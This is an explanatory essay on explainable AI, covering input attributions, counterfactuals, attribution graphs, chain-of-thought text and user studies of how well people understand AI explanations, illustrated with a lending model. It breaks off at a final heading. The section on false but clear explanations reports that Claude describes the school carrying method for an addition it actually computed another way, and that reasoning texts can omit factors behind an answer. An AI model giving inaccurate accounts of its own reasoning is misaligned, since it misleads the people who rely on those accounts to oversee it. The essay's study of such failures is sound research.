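# Helping people understand AI explanations: visualisation tools and the limits of human comprehension

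## What an AI explanation is and who reads it

An explanation of an AI system is any account, in words, numbers or pictures, of why the system produced an output or how it works. A bank's letter giving the reasons for a declined loan is an explanation, and so is a photograph with coloured patches over the regions that led a classifier to label it "fish". The research field that builds them is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation about as broadly. Its definition doesn't require an explanation to be correct or understandable. Those are separate requirements, and many explanations fail at least one.

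The first explaining programs, in the 1970s and 1980s, had an easier job because they put into sentences the rules that people had written into the system. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) for the US defence research agency DARPA, a manager could follow a simple statistical model such as logistic regression, which gives each item of information one fixed weight, and defend it to shareholders and regulators. The manager could no longer do either with a deep neural network.

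### Why a trained network does not read like code

In an ordinary program, someone has written a line such as "if the applicant missed more than three payments, decline", and someone else can find it. A neural network also runs on code, but the code mostly multiplies and adds. Each unit in the network takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, sums the results and passes a value on. A training procedure runs through examples and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the errors, so nobody chooses a weight to mean anything. A large language model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the developers of the Claude models do not understand how models do most of what they do.

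Size is only part of what makes a network hard to understand. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines a network of 20,486 weights that plays the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the weights directly, following a plan, and left all but 815 of them at zero. In the first layer, two units register the ball's direction and four work out where it will come down. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. Two AI models, working separately, turned the weights back into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A network trained the usual way is harder to understand because nearly every weight is in use, most are small, and a single function is spread over many units.

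AI models can read some of this directly. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text. The model did local arithmetic well and identified that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. But it misidentified a network that classifies satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy as one trained on pictures of animals. These were mostly single runs on one model, so they show that the mistake happens but are little evidence of how often.

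### A small lending model

Suppose a bank trains a small neural network on its past loans. The network receives five input variables (items of information about an applicant) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank approves applicants who score 0.70 or above. The average score is 0.74. One applicant scores 0.62, so the bank declines the loan.

| Input variable | This applicant | Contribution to the score |
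|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | £38,000 | +0.03 |
| Existing debt payments | £600 a month | −0.04 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | +0.06 |
| Missed payments, past two years | 2 | −0.15 |
| Amount requested | £15,000 | −0.02 |

The right-hand column is an input attribution, a score for how much each input variable contributed to the output. The five contributions add up to −0.12, which is the gap between this applicant's output and the average.

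*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts the methods for computing such scores into families. Some methods delete or mask one input and measure how the output moves. Others use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained. Shapley methods, borrowed from game theory, average the difference an input makes over the possible combinations of the other inputs. The lending model has only 16 such combinations per variable, so a computer can try them all. A page of text, where every word is an input, has too many to try, so the method has to estimate the scores.

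### The main kinds of explanation

Input attributions are displayed differently depending on the type of input. For a loan application they appear as a bar chart or a ranked list, for a text as highlighted words, and for an image as a heat map, with colour over the regions that contributed most. These are all local explanations, meaning that each concerns one output. A global explanation of the loan model would describe its behaviour across all applicants.

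A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have changed the result. In the lending case, the applicant would have scored 0.71 with one missed payment instead of two, and the bank would have approved the loan. Removing one missed payment raises the score by 0.09, though a reader of the table might expect 0.075, half of the 0.15 by which two missed payments lowered the score. Both the 0.15 and the 0.09 are correct, because the attribution compares the applicant with the average, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with a slightly different version of the same person.

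Other explanations describe the network's internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input. Researchers can visualise a feature by collecting or generating images that activate it. For one feature in an animal classifier, those images might show patches of stripes.

An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features influence one another on a single prompt. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for "Dallas is in Texas" leading to others for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the step shown in the graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes these graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps, and announces an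 interactive viewer for exploring them in openly available models.

Finally, some language models write out steps before their answer. This reasoning text, also called chain of thought, looks like the most natural explanation because the model writes it in plain sentences. When Claude was asked for a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, it wrote a chain of steps, and Anthropic's researchers found internal features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64, so in that instance the text matched the computation.

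### From system to decision

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model of what explanations are for. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises the model as a chain in which a method supplies information, the information helps someone understand, and the understanding serves a goal. A display designer has to add a step, because the information must take some visible form before anyone understands it. The chain then runs from system to explanation to display to reader to decision.

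An explanation leaves out some of the detail of the system it describes. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tool. Five attribution scores for a loan also hide interactions between factors. Existing debt, for example, may count heavily against an applicant with a low income but hardly at all against one with a high income. Similarly, in a fact-checking example from Sun, a score for the name "Rodney" does not show that the model matched the name in the claim to the same name in the evidence.

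An explanation's content can change when it is displayed. The clearest cases so far come from charts of ordinary data. In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), researchers had AI models turn descriptions into graphics, and a value of "greater than 19" became 19.1 in one chain and 19 in another. They present these observations as preliminary. Two participants in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) got opposite trends from the same data because ChatGPT had averaged the yearly values in one session and summed them in the other. The same could happen to attribution scores. A language model that puts an explanation into prose may also add to it, sometimes by design. The system in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) computes that running suits a person's cardio goals better than pilates. A language model, constrained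 by that result, then supplies the common-sense links between the activities and the goals.

*See What I Mean?* (2025) divides reading a display into perception, comprehension and interpretation, and names the display and the reader's goals and knowledge as the influences on all three. Its worked example is a heat map for a photograph that a classifier has labelled as a tench, a freshwater fish. A reader can notice the coloured patch and know that colour marks the areas that contributed to the label, but still draw the wrong conclusion about what the classifier has learned.

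A reader who understands an explanation may still make a bad decision. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank loan officer who is used to checking credit score, income and employment history in a fixed order. When given an AI score and its risk factors, the officer must choose whether to follow, modify or override the score. If the bank has not decided where the explanation fits into that routine, even a good explanation may change nothing. The paper also cites research in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched their existing beliefs, while laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model.

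### Misread, or false

A reader can misread an accurate explanation of a system, or perfectly understand a false one. People often confuse these problems, but they need different remedies. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system computed, and legibility is how easily a person can read and follow it.

A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be displayed faithfully and still be misread. The tree drawn on the page is the model, so the display cannot misrepresent it. But Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, report a finding by Bell and colleagues that people asked for the most important variable tend to pick the one at the root, where the questions begin. That can be wrong, since a question further down may separate good and bad borrowers far better. Sokol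 and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. A large tree is as transparent as a small one, but nobody can take it in whole. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces similar failures with highlighted text to the user's grasp of the model's reasoning, however convincing the highlights are.

An explanation can also be easy to understand but false. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers found that it instead used two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. Reasoning texts can fail the same way. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that they leave out factors that affected the answer, and that their words may not have the same meaning for the model as for the reader.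 In the lending case, a letter reading "your income was too low" would be short and clear but false, because income raised this applicant's score.

The clear falsehood may be the more dangerous of the two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. The judge believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning and acts on it. Testing the judge's comprehension would not reveal the problem. Only an experiment on the system, such as the swap of Texas for California, could reveal it.

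The two qualities can also conflict. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in full to a colleague, in outline to a student, and differently again to friends. The simpler versions leave things out, which may be right for their audience. Phillips and colleagues also treat both qualities as separate from whether the system's decision was correct. The attribution scores may accurately describe how the bank came to decline an applicant, even if that applicant would have repaid.

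### The readers

How much an explanation can leave out depends on who is reading it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists Langer and colleagues' classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In the lending case, the deployer is the bank, and four people read the explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) sets out what such groups need to do, and *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) covers what they already know.

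| Reader | Usually knows | Has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its data and its typical faults | What to fix before release |
| Auditor | How data and algorithms interact across systems | Whether the model meets legal and ethical rules |
| Professional user (loan officer) | Lending, but little about AI | Whether to follow the score for this applicant |
| Person affected (applicant) | Possibly neither lending nor AI | Whether to contest the decision, or what to change |

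The loan officer is the hardest reader to serve, because the explanation has to be both accurate and easy to understand. According to *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), people need a more accurate explanation the closer they work with the model. Developers have the technical background to follow one. Subject experts and decision-makers, such as the loan officer, also need accuracy but often lack basic knowledge of AI. One display cannot simply serve everyone, either. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality auditors and regulators require may conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

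Applicants may not read an explanation alone. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) counts consumers' and workers' organisations among those affected, and these can bring expertise that an individual lacks. Developers also find it hard to guess what applicants want to know, so *Information That Matters* (2024) reversed the usual procedure and let participants put their own questions to an explainer.

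### Aids to understanding

A cognitive aid is anything that supports or takes over part of the reader's mental work. A visualisation shows the five attribution scores as bars, so the reader can compare them by eye. A summary gives only the two that mattered most. A prompt to think might have the loan officer guess the score before seeing it. An assistant, usually a language model, answers questions about the explanation. Training lets the officer practise on past cases before handling new ones.

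Such aids cannot remove every obstacle. Mueller and colleagues cite four from the computer scientist Ed Felten: an algorithm may be secret; it may be too complex for a layperson; it may use defensible information to reach unreasonable decisions; or people may understand it well and still want to know how it fits with law or morality. The aids address only the complexity, so a better bar chart will not help, for example, a declined applicant who thinks the bank's policy is unjust.

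When an explanation is hard to understand because it is complex, showing which aids help means comparing people who read it with an aid to people who read the same explanation without one. The comparison should test what readers can do afterwards, because they may be wrong about how well they understood.

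## Deciding what counts as understanding and testing for it

A loan officer who looks at a chart of the five attribution scores and says "I understand" may mean that they can read the chart, predict what the model will do with the next applicant, or tell when the model is making a mistake. A study has to pick one of these abilities and test it with questions that have right answers. Officers' ratings of their own understanding often differ from the comprehension measured by their answers.

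### Five kinds of test

In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a new input. For example, a loan officer studies some explained applications, then predicts whether the model will approve a new one. A good score suggests that the officer can predict the model beyond the explained cases, but it doesn't show how. If the model is usually right, an officer who knows lending can predict most of its decisions by judging which applicants will repay, without having learned anything about the model.

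In a counterfactual simulation test, a person predicts how a model's output will change when its input changes. For example, a loan officer sees that the model declined an applicant with two missed payments, then predicts its decision for the same person with one. This is close to what an applicant needs to know before reapplying. However, the test covers only the changes the tester thought of. The officer may also learn how the model treats one applicant near the threshold and still have little idea how it treats the rest.

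In a third test, readers look for errors in a mix of right and wrong outputs. Suppose someone typed the applicant's debt payments as £6,000 a month instead of £600. A large negative score for debt could help the officer notice the mistake. This test is useful if the officer's job is to catch bad decisions, but an officer might also spot the odd figure without the explanation. The tester also has to count false alarms, because a reader who calls every output wrong will find every error.

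Another test asks people to find the cause of a model's behaviour, which is closer to what developers do. The tester plants a fault, for example by training the lending model to rely on postcodes, and asks participants what is wrong with the model. Having planted the fault, the tester knows the right answer, which is rare with trained networks. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and people look harder when they know there is something to find. If the explanation is reasoning text, the test might instead ask which earlier step a later one depended on.

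The last test measures whether people make better decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared domain experts who saw only an AI's predictions with others who also saw heat maps explaining them. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps. Since both groups had the predictions, the comparison isolates the benefit of the explanation. The result doesn't show that the experts understood the model, because a heat map could help just by drawing attention to a defect. Such a study should also report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong. If the AI is nearly always right, people can do well by following it blindly, and their average performance would hide this overreliance.

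A poor simulation score can come from readers misreading the explanation or from the explanation being unfaithful to the model. To tell which, a tester can also ask readers what the explanation shows, such as which variable lowered the applicant's score most. If they answer correctly but still mispredict the model, the tester should check whether the explanation is faithful and whether it covers the cases in the test.

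### An early model of a simulation test

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed both simulation tests in 2017. In their forward version, readers predicted the output for the same input that the explanation described. This prediction is often trivial. LIME explanations, for instance, come with a predicted probability that reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, fixed this by explaining one set of cases and testing readers on another.

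The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One task used a model that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a model that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

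Hase and Bansal also designed their tests so that participants could not score well by guessing. The model was right on half the forward-test cases and wrong on the other half, so a participant who ignored the model and always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, each edit had an even chance of changing the model's output.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had explanations. The middle two columns and the right two columns group the same answers differently.

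| Method | What participants saw | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights from a simple local model | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output should stay the same | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case, with important inputs | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
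| Decision Boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the output | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | Parts of all four | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of these gains are statistically clear. LIME improved predictions on the income records by 11.25 points from an average starting accuracy of 71% (95% interval about 2 to 20). Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.53 points from an average of 63% (interval about 1 to 18). Giving people all the methods at once produced no clear gain.

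Even these two results need some caution. The table holds 20 comparisons, so if no method worked, about one would still be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, although participants saw the same questions twice and no group repeated the test without explanations. On the counterfactual test, scores rose with all five methods, by about 6 points on average, so practice may account for part of Prototype's 9.53-point gain. Practice is a less likely cause of gains on the forward test, where the average change was close to zero.

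One test question shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for predicting how a model will rate an edited review. The model rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, but rated it negative when that word was replaced with "teary" and two others were changed. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after an explanation. Anchor's explanation gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive rating, so its rule didn't apply to the edited version.

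Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype's explanations may help only when people see them next to the case. In the forward test, some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. That is a reason for designers to keep the explanation on screen while the reader decides.

### Why ratings mislead

The same participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations scored 5.10 on the income records, where they improved accuracy by only 0.33 points. Across the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link between ratings and comprehension, though a weak one is possible.

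Psychologists had already found a reason to distrust such ratings. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain. The effect was about half a standard deviation and was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

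When people misreport how well they understand something, the wording of the question may be partly responsible. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked about a mechanism may answer the easier question of whether they can use the device. Similarly, a loan officer asked "How well do you understand this explanation?" might rate how easy the chart was to read.

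Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in readers of AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and were given a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Entries were shaded red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it, according to Shapley values. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online without one. They explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

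| Average rating | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group got 2.85 of the 8 questions right on average and the online group 2.66. Random guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned something, but not much. In the moderated group, people's ratings of their own understanding fell once they had to write an explanation. The online group spent less than half as long exploring the table, and their ratings hardly changed until they saw their scores. By the end they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

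The think-aloud recordings show one way people went wrong. A participant might remember that self-employed applicants in rural areas were high risk but miss that another variable, such as gender, also mattered. The shading gave each entry a separate colour, which made it easy to overlook how variables worked together.

Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone's predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the shading improved comprehension. The final drop in ratings may also be partly a reaction to a bad mark on a hard test. But the main finding still holds. People who rated their own understanding as middling to good could predict the model's output only slightly better than chance, and most didn't realise this until they saw the answers.

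Expertise may not protect people from overestimating their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics. A developer's confidence that they understand an explanation therefore can't replace a test of that understanding.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

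In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers from about a decade whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a related term. Only 253 also contained phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview". At least three people read and scored each of these, and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

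The true share is probably higher. The second search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation", but not before "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract reported only "a user study with 60 participants". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated their methods with users. In both surveys, which covered different papers, most researchers who proposed an explanation method did not test it on people.

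The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students even when the intended readers were pilots or doctors. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an explanation that had obvious grammatical or logical flaws. All of these papers count towards the 0.7%, so the share with good evidence of comprehension is even smaller.

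Cost is one reason for the shortage, and some researchers have replaced human readers with language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models can often predict a text classifier's outputs without seeing any explanations. Half the outputs in their test were right and half were wrong, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations made only a small difference to their scores.

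An earlier remedy was to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class 1", so the language model would have to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues then tried a dummy explanation that named the category, for example linking Class 0 to "surgeon". Although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked, it beat every real method they tested because it revealed what the labels meant.

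Human readers could take the same shortcuts. Even in a test balanced between right and wrong outputs, people may score well because they make the same mistakes as the model. Measuring how much this contributes to their scores requires a comparison group that sees no explanations.

### A worked example

Suppose the lending model approves 70% of applicants, and a study asks loan officers to predict its decisions. An officer who always answers "approve" would score 70%. A group without explanations gets 740 of 1,000 answers right, and a group with explanations gets 790 of 1,000.

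The gain is 79 − 74 = 5 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gain would vary if the study were repeated, is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 3.7 points here. The gain is therefore between about 1.3 and 8.7 points, if all the answers are independent.

Answers from the same person are rarely independent. Suppose each group has 50 officers who answer 20 questions each. An officer who has misread the colours will get many of the 20 wrong for the same reason, so those answers carry less information than 20 answers from 20 people. If the correlation between two answers from one officer is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The confidence interval becomes about 1.7 times as wide and runs from −1.3 to 11.3 points, so the 5-point gain is now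 compatible with no effect.

Reusing the same applications has a similar effect, because one unusually easy case can raise many officers' scores. Hase and Bansal accounted for both problems by recalculating their results many times with randomly resampled participants and questions.

Because 70% of the applicants were approved, answering "approve" every time would score 70%, only 4 points below the officers' average of 74%. A test with equal numbers of approved and declined applicants would lower the score for that strategy to 50% and make the officers' knowledge easier to see.

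### Judging a published study

- The task: did readers have to do something with a right answer, and does it resemble the decision they will face? Forward simulation is weak evidence for a display meant to help officers catch bad loans. Ratings alone are weaker still.
- The comparison group: did other people do the same task, with the same model outputs, but without the explanation? In a before-and-after study, look for a group that took the test twice without ever seeing one. If the study compares two explanations, check that the rival was a serious one.
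- The chance level: what would someone score by always giving the most common answer, or by ignoring the model and giving the true one? Tests of internal features need this check as well.
- New cases: did the test use cases that readers had not already seen explained, and did it include enough of the model's mistakes?
- The kind of reader: how many people took part, and do they know roughly what the intended readers know? A thousand answers from 20 computer science students are weak evidence about loan officers, and the analysis should treat them as coming from 20 people.

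## What a reader can hold in mind and what a display can take over

To see why an applicant scored 0.62, a loan officer has to compare five contributions while remembering which helped and which hurt. People do this in working memory, which holds a small amount of information while they use it. If an explanation contains more than working memory can hold, the officer forgets some of it before using it. A designer can cut some of the material or display it so that the officer doesn't have to remember it. Both choices depend on how much working memory can hold.

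### Seven items or four chunks

The best-known estimate of how much people can hold in mind is in Miller's (1956) *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. People can repeat back about seven unrelated digits, but they can remember more by grouping items into chunks that they treat as single units. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123. These twelve digits make four chunks for a reader who recognises groups such as the emergency number (911) and James Bond's number (007).

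In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan (2010) estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in the central store. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from rehearsal, the silent repetition that people use to keep a phone number in mind. When Chen and Cowan prevented rehearsal in an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words. Someone reading an unfamiliar explanation is probably in a similar position, because it is hard to repeat old numbers silently while reading new ones.

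Capacity also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people held around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Most readers of a chart with eight colours in its legend will therefore have to keep checking the legend. Psychologists still disagree about the size of the limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares a four-unit model with a seven-unit one in five experiments. In one visual task, capacity was about the same whether participants saw the material briefly or for longer. The dispute matters little to a display designer, since even the small table of attribution scores for the declined applicant has fifteen entries.

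What counts as a chunk depends on the reader. An experienced loan officer may combine debt payments of £600 a month and an income of £38,000 a year into one familiar figure, 19% of income, while the applicant may see two unrelated amounts.

Chunks also hide information, as *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates with speed. Speed is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as a single position on a dial. That position is easier to hold in mind and is enough for someone who only wants the current speed, but it doesn't show how speed would change with distance or time. Similarly, the officer can't tell from the figure of 19% whether a change came from the applicant's debts or income.

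### Variables that people must consider together

Some relationships can't be understood one variable at a time. A loan model, for instance, may count debt more heavily against applicants with low incomes. Suppose this difference is 0.09 on the model's score for people who are new to their jobs, but only 0.03 for people who have been in them for years. To describe the effect of debt, a reader has to keep debt, income and time in the job in mind together, plus a fourth variable if the pattern also depends on the size of the loan.

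In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how far people can follow such interactions. They recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading this kind of data. Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data, for example on cake preferences, with a verbal description, and participants had to choose the wording that matched the graph. Every variable had two values, such as fresh and frozen.

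A graph with more variables normally has more bars, so a drop in accuracy might only mean that people had more to read. Halford and colleagues therefore compared one problem with four variables against two problems with three variables each, and kept the number of bars and the amount of text about equal. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly with the fourth variable. With five variables, participants did no better than chance, and Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables is about the limit.

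The participants were experienced, so lack of training probably doesn't explain why they failed at five variables. But the experiment used one kind of graph and one kind of question, and the limit applies to variables that people have to consider at once. Five attribution scores are easier because they leave out interactions, so a reader can take them one by one and add them up. An officer who needs to know when debt matters will need at least some of those interactions, and a display should probably show those interactions two or three variables at a time.

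The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that participants' confidence fell along with their performance. In Chromik and colleagues' online study, by contrast, people hardly changed their ratings of their own understanding until they saw their marks. People may notice when they can't work out how the parts of a problem fit together, but not when they have worked it out wrongly. The university also warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task by ignoring some of the variables. The danger is greatest under time pressure and when circumstances combine in unusual ways, as with an odd loan application late in the day.

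### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

An explanation can be long in several ways, so the common advice to keep it short is ambiguous. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to find out which kinds of length matter most. They recruited 600 people online and showed them rules that supposedly came from an AI system, such as what a particular alien eats when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. The rules were about aliens so that participants couldn't answer from general knowledge. Participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Half the experiments were about recipes and half about medicines.

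Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), largely the same team, recruited another 900 people for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and added two tasks. In one, participants used the rules to work out a recommendation themselves, a form of forward simulation. In the other, they judged whether changing one input would affect the verdict on a recommendation, a form of counterfactual simulation.

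Both teams varied the number of lines, the number of terms in the outcome half of a line, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition appeared. A new concept was a name for a combination of conditions, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing". The table shows how many extra seconds people took for each addition, with the recipe figure before the medicine figure.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
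|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more term in the outcome | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |
| Spelling the concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

New concepts added the most time in every column. Increasing them from one to five, the full range Lage and colleagues tested, added roughly 20 seconds, while length added about 10. Repetition added little time, and its effect was statistically clear in only one of the four experiments that tested it.

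The last row surprised both teams. People were faster when the long condition stayed in the line, although the teams had expected a name like "windy" to save time because the reader wouldn't have to work through the condition again. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a definition adds a line, which gives the reader more than one relevant place to look. The result also fits what psychologists know about chunks, which save effort only after someone has learned them. Readers had to learn that "windy" means coughing. A term the reader already knows, such as "debt-to-income ratio" for a loan officer, would probably slow the reader less, though neither experiment tested familiar terms.

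These changes had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect from any of them. Narayanan and colleagues found a few, but they were inconsistent. In the medicine experiments, people made more errors when explanations were longer and fewer when they contained extra concepts. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so a harder explanation mostly made people slower. Both also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in the earlier study and 367 of the 900 in the later one. A loan officer with two minutes per case can't always slow down, and might make the errors that these participants avoided by taking longer.

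In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and made more errors. This is a problem for declined applicants, who mainly want to know what would change the decision.

Participants in both studies gave worse ratings to explanations that took longer to use. Hase and Bansal found no link between ratings and correct predictions, but the findings are compatible, because ratings may reflect how much work an explanation takes without reflecting how much people learn from it. Lage and colleagues also note that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they had a financial reason to dislike slow explanations.

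Both teams wrote the rules by hand and treated them as a complete and accurate description of the imaginary system. The experiments therefore measure only how easily people can read and use an explanation. With a real network, cutting lines or concepts to save the reader ten seconds may also make the explanation less faithful to the network.

### Two input variables or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model that people could in principle work out by hand. The model used two input variables for some participants and eight for others. Some saw the weight the model gave each variable, while others saw only its predictions. All the participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and the models behaved almost identically,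 so differences between the groups had to come from what the display showed about the model.

Participants looked at an apartment, predicted what the model would say, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-variable model were the best at predicting its output. Research on working memory would suggest this, since people can manage two multiplications and a sum in their heads, but not eight multiplications. Although these participants understood the model better, they didn't follow its advice more closely than the others did.

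More troubling, people who could see the model's weights corrected its errors on unusual apartments less than people who saw no weights. One of these apartments had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added a fixed amount for each bathroom. The result is surprising because the weight on bathrooms showed the cause of the error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload. People who were busy with the weights paid less attention to the apartment. In a later experiment, drawing attention to the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage, which supports their view. The weights were a completely faithful explanation, because they were the model. So a faithful explanation that helps readers predict a model may still make them worse at catching its mistakes. If researchers had measured only forward simulation,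 they would have judged the two-variable display a success.

For the lending model, this suggests that the loan application should get at least as much room on the screen as the attribution scores. If an applicant's details are unusual, the display should flag them before the officer reads the scores.

### Fourteen years of reading

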